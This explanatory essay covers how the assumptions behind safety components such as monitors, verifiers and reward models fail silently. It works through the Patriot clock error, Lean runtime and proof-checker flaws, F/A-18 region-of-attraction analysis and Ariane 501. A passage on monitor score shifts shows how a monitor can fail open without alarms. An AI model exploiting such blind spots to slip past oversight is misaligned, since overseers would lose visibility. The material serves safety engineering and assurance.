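# How to tell when the assumptions behind a safety monitor, verifier or reward model no longer hold

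## What it means for a safety component to have limits

A safety component is a part of a system that others rely on to prevent, detect or score unsafe behavior. Examples include a monitor that checks for dangerous requests to a language model, a verifier that checks whether software meets its specification, a fallback controller that takes over from a less trusted one, and a reward model, which learns from human preferences and whose scores engineers use to train another model or select among its outputs. People trust such a component because of a guarantee, which is a property that someone has established by proof, test or statistics. Every guarantee depends on assumptions, which are conditions that must be true of the real system or its surroundings for the guarantee to apply. The component's domain of validity is the set of situations in which these assumptions hold. A silent lapse occurs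 when an assumption fails without raising an alarm and people keep relying on the guarantee.

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, was operating outside the conditions it was designed for. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours at one location. At Dhahran, the target was a Scud missile flying at about Mach 5, and the battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

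The fault was in how the Patriot's computer handled time. After the radar detects an object, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next, and processes only the signals from that area, the "range gate". The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and converting the count to a real number in 24-bit registers lost a little precision. The resulting error increased the longer the system ran, and it shifted the range gate further for faster targets.

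| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours without a restart, a Scud would fall outside the gate. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the error to zero. The calculation was accurate enough for the use its designers had in mind, but the battery at Dhahran was being used differently.

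### From a model to the real system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this dependence a general form. They write about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but nothing in the form is special to them:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model that engineers analyze, and x is the material they use in design, such as training data or calibration logs. The real system is w, the environment it operates in is e, and u = (w, e, m, x) is all four together. The abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model, and the operational guarantee G is the corresponding property of the real system. The assumption A links the two guarantees. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". So if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model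 and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

An assumption here must be a statement that could be either true or false. One example is "The data arriving in operation follow the same distribution as the data used for calibration", which involves all four parts of u. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation could contradict it.

If the assumptions A fail, the guarantee G may still be true, but the reason to believe it is gone. A Patriot that had run for 15 hours was well past its design limits but, by the Army's figures, could still have tracked a Scud. The proof about the model also remains valid, so re-checking it will not reveal the problem. Gopinath (2026) stresses in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a lost guarantee need not indicate a faulty proof, because the system may have left the conditions under which the proof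 applies.

### Which assumptions researchers write down

Li and colleagues also asked which assumptions appear in published work. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on assurance during operation) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They recorded the guarantee each assumption supports and any stated consequence of its failure, tried to write the assumption as a formula, and then gave it one or more of 14 tags.

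Of the 637 tags Li and colleagues assigned, 53.8 percent concerned modeling, which covers how the system was simplified and whether the simplification was faithful. Sensing and perception together received 8.5 percent. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance. This is surprising because missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to become unsafe. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They contrast these with a controller by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof explicitly limits how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length.

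Assumptions about neural networks were rarer still, although the systems under study often contain such networks. Those stated were typically properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change when the input changes. Most papers treated the network as a generic smooth function, so if the guarantee later fails, it is unclear whether anybody had examined the relevant property of the network. Many safety and robustness claims also held only from a declared set of starting states, such as a region of attraction, from which a controlled system returns to its operating point. A reader could easily think these claims held from any starting state.

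Their recommendations are fairly modest. Authors should give bounds on sensor noise, dropouts and delay, and the minimum detection rate for objects that matter to safety, and then show how the result changes as these bounds loosen. For a neural component they should report at least a few numbers, such as calibration error or the limits of its operating domain. For random effects the survey proposes a common template:

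Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

D is the process that produced the design data, and Ω is the distribution of runs in operation. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 of every 100 repetitions of the data collection should yield a system that meets its guarantee on at least 99 percent of runs. Both figures hold only for the stated D and Ω, so the template gives no guarantee if the runs in operation come from a different distribution.

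These figures count published statements, so they are weak evidence about engineering practice. Page limits may explain some omissions, and the search terms probably favored papers on modeling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broadest tag, "system abstraction", may have absorbed assumptions about sensing or networks that were part of a larger model. The 8.5 percent may therefore understate how often these analyses involve sensing, and it is better evidence of how rarely papers state assumptions about sensing explicitly.

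### Three ways to be outside the domain

The Patriot system at Dhahran had to track a faster target and run continuously for longer than it was designed for. The Army modified its software six times during the conflict, but its weapons control computer was still based on a 1970s design.

A system can also change while its surroundings stay the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, warns that validation with one gripper, payload or controller does not carry over to another. A software update can have the same effect.

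An assumption may also have been false from the start. A team of AI agents used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to write a compression library and prove that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using an AI agent to run over 105 million tests on the library. The tests found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a tiny number, so data could overflow a buffer of about 23 bytes. A malicious file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the error. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, but every version of Lean up to then had the flaw.

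The right check depends on why the assumption doesn't hold. Tests for distribution shift, which compare incoming data with the data used for calibration, may reveal that the surroundings have changed. A version record shows when the system itself has changed. Neither can detect an assumption that was false from the start, because both detect only changes.

### Why violated assumptions matter so much

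Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, argues that when a critical system's software fails, the main reason will be that an assumption behind its design or certification does not hold. Aviation certification requires such thorough testing of flight-critical code against its requirements that the code nearly always meets them, and accidents seldom happen within the conditions that designers anticipated. The remaining failures occur when the requirements, or the assumptions behind them, do not fit the situation. Rushby attributes these to oversights, unanticipated circumstances, and "software aging", where the software stays the same while its environment changes.

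One of Rushby's examples is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 while its other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, with the one judged healthier in charge. Both had known faults that the rules for flight allowed, but the one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. The backup systems stayed idle because the computers did not report that both had failed. A monitor checking each computer against its detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the requirements themselves were at fault.

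Rushby supports this claim with experience and a handful of incidents, but gives no count of failures by cause. The reasoning is also strongest for certified software. Where ordinary programming errors are still common, they may well do more harm than false assumptions.

Rushby's remedy is to include the assumptions in the safety argument, in the form A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, meaning that one can prove the requirement R from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S. Engineers can then ask what evidence supports each assumption, what could make it false, and what would follow if it were. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the system in operation, can check some of the assumptions.

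### Stating, observing and acting in time

Writing an assumption down, checking whether it holds, and acting before harm occurs are separate tasks, and the two weeks before the Patriot failure at Dhahran show how each can go wrong. On February 11, the Army's project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of running. Officials released a software correction on February 16, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On February 21, they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number, because they assumed nobody would run a battery that long. The correction reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud attack there.

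*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that for every condition they monitor, engineers should specify the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold that counts as loss of validity, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For the Patriot, a very simple specification could have used hours since the last restart as the signal, a threshold well under 20 hours, and a restart of about a minute as the response.

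GAO found that American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. Since nobody was measuring, the absence of reported trouble was little evidence that those batteries were working properly. Gopinath recommends that a monitor distinguish three states of an assumption: established, violated and unknown. Missing, stale or ambiguous evidence belongs under "unknown". Concluding that an assumption holds because no violation was seen requires a separate argument that the monitor would have caught any violation that matters. A condition that held at the last check may also fail before the next action. If it can fail arbitrarily fast and the action is irreversible, periodic checks cannot protect the action. Gopinath adds that the fallback must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggered it.

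### Monitors have assumptions too

On August 1, 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions on autopilot. The unit that supplied its motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure assumed at most one. Rushby holds that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because detecting faulty components is the hard part of fault tolerance. That claim seems a little too strong for this case. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a software anomaly, present from the start and missed in testing, that let the unit process data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, so at least some of the relevant information was available on board.

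For assumptions that really can't be observed, Rushby suggests watching for departures from the behavior seen in testing. Such a departure could be a real error or just an untested situation, and the right response may be only to log it.

A check can cause harm when its own assumption is false. On May 12, 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. Its software treated any such value as implausible and reset the display. But the roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to recover from a major upset.

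Proof checkers also have limits. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a string function in Lean whose logical definition and compiled code gave different results for the same input. One returned an empty string and the other a non-empty one. Together they yielded a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean accepted a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was sound. The trick worked only for proofs that also rely on the compiler, and anyone could see that reliance by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

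### How a monitor errs

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Suppose four harmful cases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four harmful cases and flags one of the five harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only two harmful cases.

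AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The harmful case scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Now suppose that some change in the system halves every score, or pushes every score halfway towards 1, while the threshold stays at 0.5.

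| Scores | Harmful cases caught | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 20% | 0.85 |
| Halved | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.85 |
| Pushed halfway to 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.85 |

Halving or raising the scores changes neither their order nor the AUROC. If the scores are halved, the monitor fails open, which means it lets through what it should stop. It also produces no alarms, so from outside the failure looks much like a period with nothing to stop. If the scores are raised, the monitor fails closed and stops what it should let through, which users will probably notice within minutes. The Patriot failed open, while the A300's display check failed closed and the result was still unsafe. There may be no harmless way to stop, for instance when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

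### A running confidence in each assumption

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes that a system should continuously estimate the probability that each assumption holds. Flagging an assumption only as broken or intact discards information, especially when nobody can observe it directly. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The safety proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modeled, that its distance readings have bounded error, and that its obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports ones that aren't there.

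Which assumptions matter depends on the situation. For example, the detector's tendency to miss obstacles matters only while it reports none, and false detections matter only while it reports one. Designers write these relations beforehand as a logical formula, which determines how to combine the separate estimates. Since a violated assumption does not always lead to an accident, the combined figure should be a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe.

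*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in simulation on an underpowered car climbing a hill and on the underwater vehicle. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the system's state was among those the proof covered, and the other, a model monitor, checked whether recent behavior fit the verified model. The researchers calibrated each monitor so that an assumption given 80 percent confidence would hold about 80 percent of the time. They then combined the monitors' confidences, most simply by multiplying them, so that 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Multiplying is exact only if the assumptions hold or fail independently, and a condition such as murky water could make several fail at once.

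When the assumptions failed, the car reached its goal in only 18 percent of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6 percent. The product predicted safety with an AUROC of 0.78 for the car, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for its two monitors alone. For the underwater vehicle, the AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66, so the second monitor added little.

When the researchers tuned the monitors to be more cautious, the car's model monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious in its predictions at 90 percent confidence and above, which an operator would be most inclined to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such confidence as an early warning and leaving the final judgment of safety to something else. The calibration data also came from the same pool of simulated runs as the test data, so the calibration depends on future runs resembling them.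 A later paper, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), presents a method that checks how well a probabilistic model of a camera-based system fits a new environment and weakens the safety guarantee where the fit is poor.

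## Linear analysis and the falling-leaf losses of the F/A-18

A flight control law is the rule by which an aircraft's computers turn sensor readings and pilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers usually check that such a law is stable by linearization, which approximates the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones near one operating point. The resulting guarantee holds close to that point, but linearization does not determine how close the aircraft must stay. The control law of the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet had ample stability margins by the classical linear tests, but an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf destroyed 18 of the aircraft.

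### What a linear model leaves out

Suppose x lists the quantities that describe a system, such as angles and rotation rates, and dx/dt = f(x) gives their rates of change. At an operating point x\*, f(x\*) = 0, so the system stays there if nothing disturbs it. For a small disturbance z, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x\* + z) = f(x\*) + Az + r(z)

The first term on the right is zero. The matrix A holds the slopes of f at x\*, and the remainder r(z) contains the terms with squares, cubes and products of disturbances. Halving a small disturbance halves Az but cuts the remainder to about a quarter. Engineers therefore drop the remainder close to the operating point and work with dz/dt = Az.

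The solutions of this linear model consist of terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where the λ are the eigenvalues of A. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all the terms decay to zero, and a theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that the original system also returns to x\* from some neighborhood of it. The size of this neighborhood depends on the remainder, which the linear model omits, so it can't be determined from the eigenvalues. Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, describe linearized analysis as valid only over an infinitesimally small neighborhood.

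Linearization often replaces the sine of an angle with the angle itself, in radians. This overstates the sine by about 0.5 percent at 10 degrees, 5 percent at 30 degrees and 21 percent at 60 degrees, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the relative error. A system can still be stable where this error is large. For example, a hanging pendulum with friction returns to rest from well beyond 60 degrees, even though the linear model predicts its motion poorly at such angles.

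### A region of attraction worked out in full

In the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + x³, the slope at x = 0 is −1, so the linear model is dx/dt = −x, whose solutions shrink to zero from any starting value. The true system also has resting points at x = 1 and x = −1. If it starts at x = 2, x grows at an initial rate of −2 + 8 = 6 and becomes infinite after about 0.14 units of time.

Lyapunov's method finds the boundary without solving the equation. Take V = x²/2, which behaves like an energy in that it is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change along the motion is

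dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −x² + x⁴ = −x²(1 − x²)

This is negative when 0 < |x| < 1, so V keeps falling and x returns to zero. When |x| > 1, V grows. The region of attraction, the set of all starting states that return to zero, is therefore the interval −1 < x < 1.

Replacing x³ with 100x³ leaves the linear model and its eigenvalue unchanged but shrinks the region of attraction to |x| < 0.1. Any test that uses only the linear model must therefore rate the two systems equally, although only the original recovers from a disturbance of 0.5.

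With several variables, engineers look for a bounded level set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ γ, on which V falls everywhere except at the operating point. Checking only the starting state isn't enough, because the state could drift into an area where V rises. A trajectory could leave the level set only if V rose, so the whole set lies inside the region of attraction, which may be larger.

### The falling leaf

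In a falling leaf, the aircraft rolls and yaws back and forth in phase, at up to about 120 degrees per second in roll and 50 in yaw. The angle of attack, between the wing and the oncoming air, can reach 70 degrees. The sideslip, the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air, swings between 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right. The sideslip drives the rolling, and the combined roll and yaw pitch the nose up more strongly than the tail can push it down.

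In a master's thesis on flight tests of new F/A-18 control software, Mitchell (2004) counts 20 aircraft lost to out-of-control flight since November 1980 and attributes 18 of those losses to the falling leaf. Sohl (2004), in *F/A-18A/B/C/D Flight Control Computer Software Upgrade*, also gives a total of 20. An aircraft in a falling leaf typically lost 12,000 feet of altitude, and occasionally twice that. Mitchell, a Navy test pilot, lost about 14,000 feet in a 1998 out-of-control incident that had not clearly become a falling leaf.

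Near the limits of most aircraft, wind noise, buffeting or sluggish controls warn the pilot. Mitchell writes that these signs were much fainter in the Hornet, whose control system kept it pleasant to fly until just before it departed from controlled flight. The Navy had known about the problem since the early 1980s, but a pilot could still leave the domain of validity with little warning.

The recovery procedure also depended on an untested assumption. For nearly 20 years, the flight manual's recovery procedure was to push the stick fully forward, based only on simulation. When the Navy tried this in flight in 1999, it made the departure worse. Releasing the controls worked so well over five test flights that the testers called it "very dependable", and the Navy changed the manual. Seven more falling-leaf mishaps occurred from 2000 on.

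In 1990 the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had proposed fixing the problem by estimating the sideslip and its rate of change and feeding both back into the control law. Pilots feared that this would reduce maneuverability, and the Navy dropped the plan in 1993. Engineers then used the idea in a newer model, the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet. With ten more losses of older Hornets forecast, at 40 million dollars each, the Navy adapted the Super Hornet's control law for them and released it in 2003. The test program included 48 spins and 63 tailslides, in which the aircraft runs out of speed while pointing upward and slides back. The new law suppressed the falling leaf throughout the tests and improved maneuverability at high angles of attack.

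### What the linear tests showed

In the two-part paper *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas applied linear and nonlinear analysis to the old and new control laws. For the linear part, they used eight flight conditions at 350 feet per second and 25,000 feet, with bank angles up to 35 degrees and sideslip of either 0 or 10 degrees.

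The classical measures of stability are the gain margin, how far the strength of a feedback signal can change before the system becomes unstable, and the phase margin, how much delay the system tolerates. Certification typically requires a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, about a doubling of the signal, and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. Chakraborty and colleagues tested one control surface at a time and found that both control laws easily met these requirements, with the old law having the larger gain margin in the ailerons.

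More advanced linear tests allow for several modeling errors at once. One of them, µ analysis, finds the smallest error that would destabilize the system. The two laws still looked alike when each control channel had its own separate error. The test showed a difference when the errors could couple the channels, so that a command to one surface also affected another.

| Linear test, in flight with 10 degrees of sideslip | Old law | New law |
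|---|---|---|
| Aileron gain margin | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB |
| Rudder gain margin | 21.8 dB | 21.7 dB |
| Rudder phase margin | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Smallest destabilizing error, channels separate | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Smallest destabilizing error, channels coupled | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Worst sideslip response, aerodynamic coefficients off by up to 10% | 2.41 | 0.75 |

The smaller number is better in the last row. The new law does better on the coupled and sideslip tests, but these tests still describe small disturbances, and no linear model of the aircraft reproduces the falling leaf.

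### Estimating the region of attraction

For the nonlinear analysis, Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the largest ellipsoid of starting states that fits inside the region of attraction. The ellipsoid is xᵀNx ≤ β, where x has seven entries (six for the aircraft's motion and one for the controller's internal state) and N scales each entry by its normal range. With β = 1, it extends from the operating point by 10 degrees in sideslip, 25 degrees in angle of attack and 35 degrees per second in roll rate. Its width in every direction grows with the square root of β.

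To prove that V falls throughout a level set, one has to show that an expression is nonnegative at infinitely many states. The sum-of-squares method does this by looking for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative anywhere. For example, Seiler and colleagues write x² − 4xy + 7y² as (x − 2y)² + 3y². Software can search for such decompositions efficiently with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization over matrices.

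The proof needs to hold only inside the level set, so the method brings in a multiplier s, itself a sum of squares, and tries to make the following expression a sum of squares as well:

−dV/dt − (γ − V)s

Inside the level set, γ − V is at least zero, so −dV/dt cannot be negative there. In the one-variable example above, the choice s = 2x² gives

x² − x⁴ − (γ − x²/2) · 2x² = (1 − 2γ)x²

For any γ below 1/2, this is a positive multiple of a square. Since V = x²/2, the condition covers every x strictly between −1 and 1, the same region found earlier.

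For the F/A-18, V is unknown too, and the product of V and s makes the search much harder. The software therefore alternates between improving s with V fixed and improving V with s fixed, for as long as the ellipsoid grows. With a fourth-degree V, the search took over seven hours for each law. To find an upper bound on β, Chakraborty and colleagues ran two million simulations per law, looking for the smallest ellipsoid with a starting state from which the aircraft lost control.

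| Bound on β | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with the V from the linear model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Proof with an improved second-degree V | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Proof with a fourth-degree V | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Smallest counterexample in simulation | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The largest ellipsoid thus has a β between 2.006 and 2.298 for the old law, and between 4.299 and 5.895 for the new one. These ranges do not overlap, so slack in the proofs cannot explain the difference. The proven region became about 46 percent wider in every direction, which in seven dimensions makes its volume about 14 times as large. For sideslip alone, the limit rose from about 14 to 21 degrees.

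The first row of the table shows that a linear model can give a proven radius, but for the old law that radius allows less than one degree of sideslip. Seiler and colleagues repeated the comparison in a steeper turn at lower speed, and the proven region for the new law was again larger than the simulated limit for the old one.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the original validation missed the falling leaf for lack of suitable analysis tools, since a nonlinear simulation model can reproduce the motion. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they knew which law had failed and chose flight conditions likely to produce the falling leaf. They also give no minimum β comparable to the 6-decibel rule, so it is unclear whether an engineer who had seen only the old law's value of 2.0 would have objected to it. Simulations started from the right states might also have revealed the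 motion without any new method. Practice has changed slowly. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) still describes flight control validation as based heavily on linear analysis and simulation.

### What the nonlinear result assumes

The sum-of-squares method works only on polynomials, so Chakraborty and colleagues approximated the aircraft's equations with cubic ones. They fitted these within 10 degrees of sideslip and 25 degrees of angle of attack on either side of the operating point. Both proven ellipsoids extend beyond those limits, and they acknowledge that the estimated region may be larger than the region where the polynomial model is valid. They also compared the polynomial with the original equations at 30,000 random states per control law. It was within 10 percent at 88 percent of states for the old law and about 90 percent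 for the new one. That is decent agreement for engineering purposes, but a Lyapunov proof has to hold at every state, including the 10 or 12 percent where the error was larger.

The original equations were also approximate. The flight data behind them included no measurements with sideslip, so Chakraborty and colleagues made the airframe's side force and its rolling and yawing moments proportional to sideslip. They note that this amounts to a linearization, which is awkward here because large sideslip drives the falling leaf.

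The analysis also holds speed and thrust constant, sets the pilot's input to zero and ignores limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. The last omission may matter because Mitchell blames slow recoveries on a lack of nose-down control power. The proven ellipsoid is a conservative inner estimate, so an aircraft outside it may still recover. But it is conservative only relative to the polynomial model, and errors in that model could make the real region smaller than the proven one.

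In principle, a runtime monitor could compute xᵀNx during flight and raise an alarm, or hand control to a backup, before the aircraft leaves the proven region. This would have been hard in the Hornet, which has no sideslip sensor and whose angle-of-attack probes read only up to 35 degrees, while the old control law's proven region extended to about 55 degrees.

### Gain scheduling

A linear analysis covers one operating point, so engineers usually repeat it at many points and let the control law vary between them. With gain scheduling, the computer sets the gain (strength) of each feedback signal according to measured speed, angle of attack or similar quantities. In the Hornet, for example, the gain on roll rate ranges from 0.8 at low speed to 0.08 at high speed.

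Gain scheduling widens the range of flight conditions that the linear analysis covers, but it adds assumptions. Each linear analysis holds the operating point fixed, so the flight condition should change slowly compared with the aircraft's own motion. In a falling leaf, the angle of attack can swing through more than 60 degrees within seconds. The schedule also depends on correct measurements. If a Hornet's measured speed were low when its true speed was high, the computer could apply a roll-rate gain ten times too strong, even if every gain in the table was right for its own speed.

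An X-31, an experimental US-German jet, crashed on January 19, 1995, after a failure of this kind. According to NASA, ice in its nose probe caused incorrect data to reach the flight computers, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected safely. Levine, in *X-31's loss*, explains that the airspeed data was wrong and that the computers were responsible for reconfiguring the aircraft for lower speed. The probe had no heater because researchers thought it unnecessary in the desert, a NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995). It had flown more than 300 times over 20 months, according to Flight Test Safety Fact, but that record could support the assumption only for the weather on those flights. NASA's *Single-string Pitot-static Air Data in Inherently Unstable Aircraft* (1995) notes that the jet was unstable by design and that its stability depended on this one unheated source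 of air data.

The Hornet's redesign faced a similar problem, because the new control law needed to know the angle of attack well above 35 degrees to set its gains and estimate sideslip. The engineers could not change the hardware, so they wrote software that estimates the angle from the position of the tail surfaces. The software starts to blend this estimate with the probe readings at 31 degrees, and by 33 degrees it uses only the estimate for roll and yaw control. In the first round of flight tests, the estimate was inaccurate when the aircraft carried external stores, and the engineers corrected it for the final version.

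The tests also exposed the assumption that only the pilot would move the stick. When the computer detected a spin, it displayed an arrow, and if the stick then moved more than 0.3 inches in the arrow's direction, the computer switched to a spin-recovery mode. But the arrow could also appear in a falling leaf, and the violent side forces could move the stick while nobody was touching it. The computer then treated the movement as a command and switched off all feedback, including the new sideslip signals that were meant to stop the falling leaf. Engineers raised the threshold to about 0.75 inches. Mitchell reports that the test team had seen the stick move by more than an inch on its own, so the change made false switching rarer but didn't rule it out.

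### Certified regions for neural controllers

Researchers now compute regions of attraction for neural network controllers. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train one network as the controller and another as V. They first train the controller to imitate one designed from the linearized system, then train both networks together on states where V does not decrease.

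A verifier then divides a box of states into cells and computes, for each cell, an upper limit on how much V can change in one time step. If this limit is negative in every cell, V falls throughout the box. Because time is discrete, the state could still jump out of the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V in a surrounding band wide enough to contain every such jump, and certify only the states whose V lies below it. They then enlarge the box ring by ring to extend the certified region.

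The check leaves out a small neighborhood of the operating point, where V decreases too little to verify numerically, so it does not establish that the system settles exactly at that point. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses linear analysis to fill this gap. For a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, the eigenvalues establish stability close to the operating point, and an automated solver verifies the Lyapunov conditions over the rest of a stated domain.

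Ledesma Martin and Pauli demonstrate their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, both far simpler than an aircraft. Larger systems are harder partly because the region of attraction becomes a vanishing fraction of the domain as the number of dimensions grows, so random samples almost always miss it (*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, 2025). The certificate also assumes that the equations of motion are known. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing for uncertainty in the system, and also handles limits that the state must not cross, but someone still has to show that the allowance for uncertainty is large enough for the real system.

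## Safety analyses reused on a changed vehicle: Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

An unchanged F/A-18 could fly outside the region where its analysis applied. A safety analysis can also fail to apply before the first flight, if a manufacturer reuses it on a new vehicle. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried a navigation unit whose designers had based their analysis on Ariane 4's flights. Boeing certified the 737 MAX using assumptions about pilots carried over from earlier programs, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

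### Ariane 501: from one number to the loss of the rocket

Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The rocket had two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby. The main computer used their data to steer the rocket by swiveling the engine nozzles.

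Part of each unit's software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. It also calculated a number, the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias went over that limit and the conversion failed. As its specification required for any such error, the software reported a failure, saved a record and shut down the processor.

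The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The main computer used these data as measurements and swiveled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, the aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters off, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

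### Why engineers left the conversion unprotected

The engineers had analyzed every operation that might raise an error, including conversions like this one, and found seven variables at risk. To keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected on the grounds that they were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

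The assumption that the horizontal bias would stay within range was correct for Ariane 4. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5. If the bias grew steadily and in proportion to that velocity, an Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds to reach the value that Ariane 5 reached in 30. The actual growth was surely less regular, but the alignment software ran for only about 40 seconds after lift-off, so Ariane 4 had a wide margin.

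Lions found no evidence, however, that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze the unprotected variables, and nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The safety margin was real, but it depended on Ariane 4's flight path, and the engineers had not stated this.

The alignment software did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running so that controllers could halt a countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. This is usually a sensible rule, but the software's good record also depended on the rocket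 it flew on.

### Why the tests missed it

The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on Ariane 5's countdown and flight path, though it did test it under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on the rocket. Engineers could have run the missing test on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. According to Lions, it would have exposed the failure.

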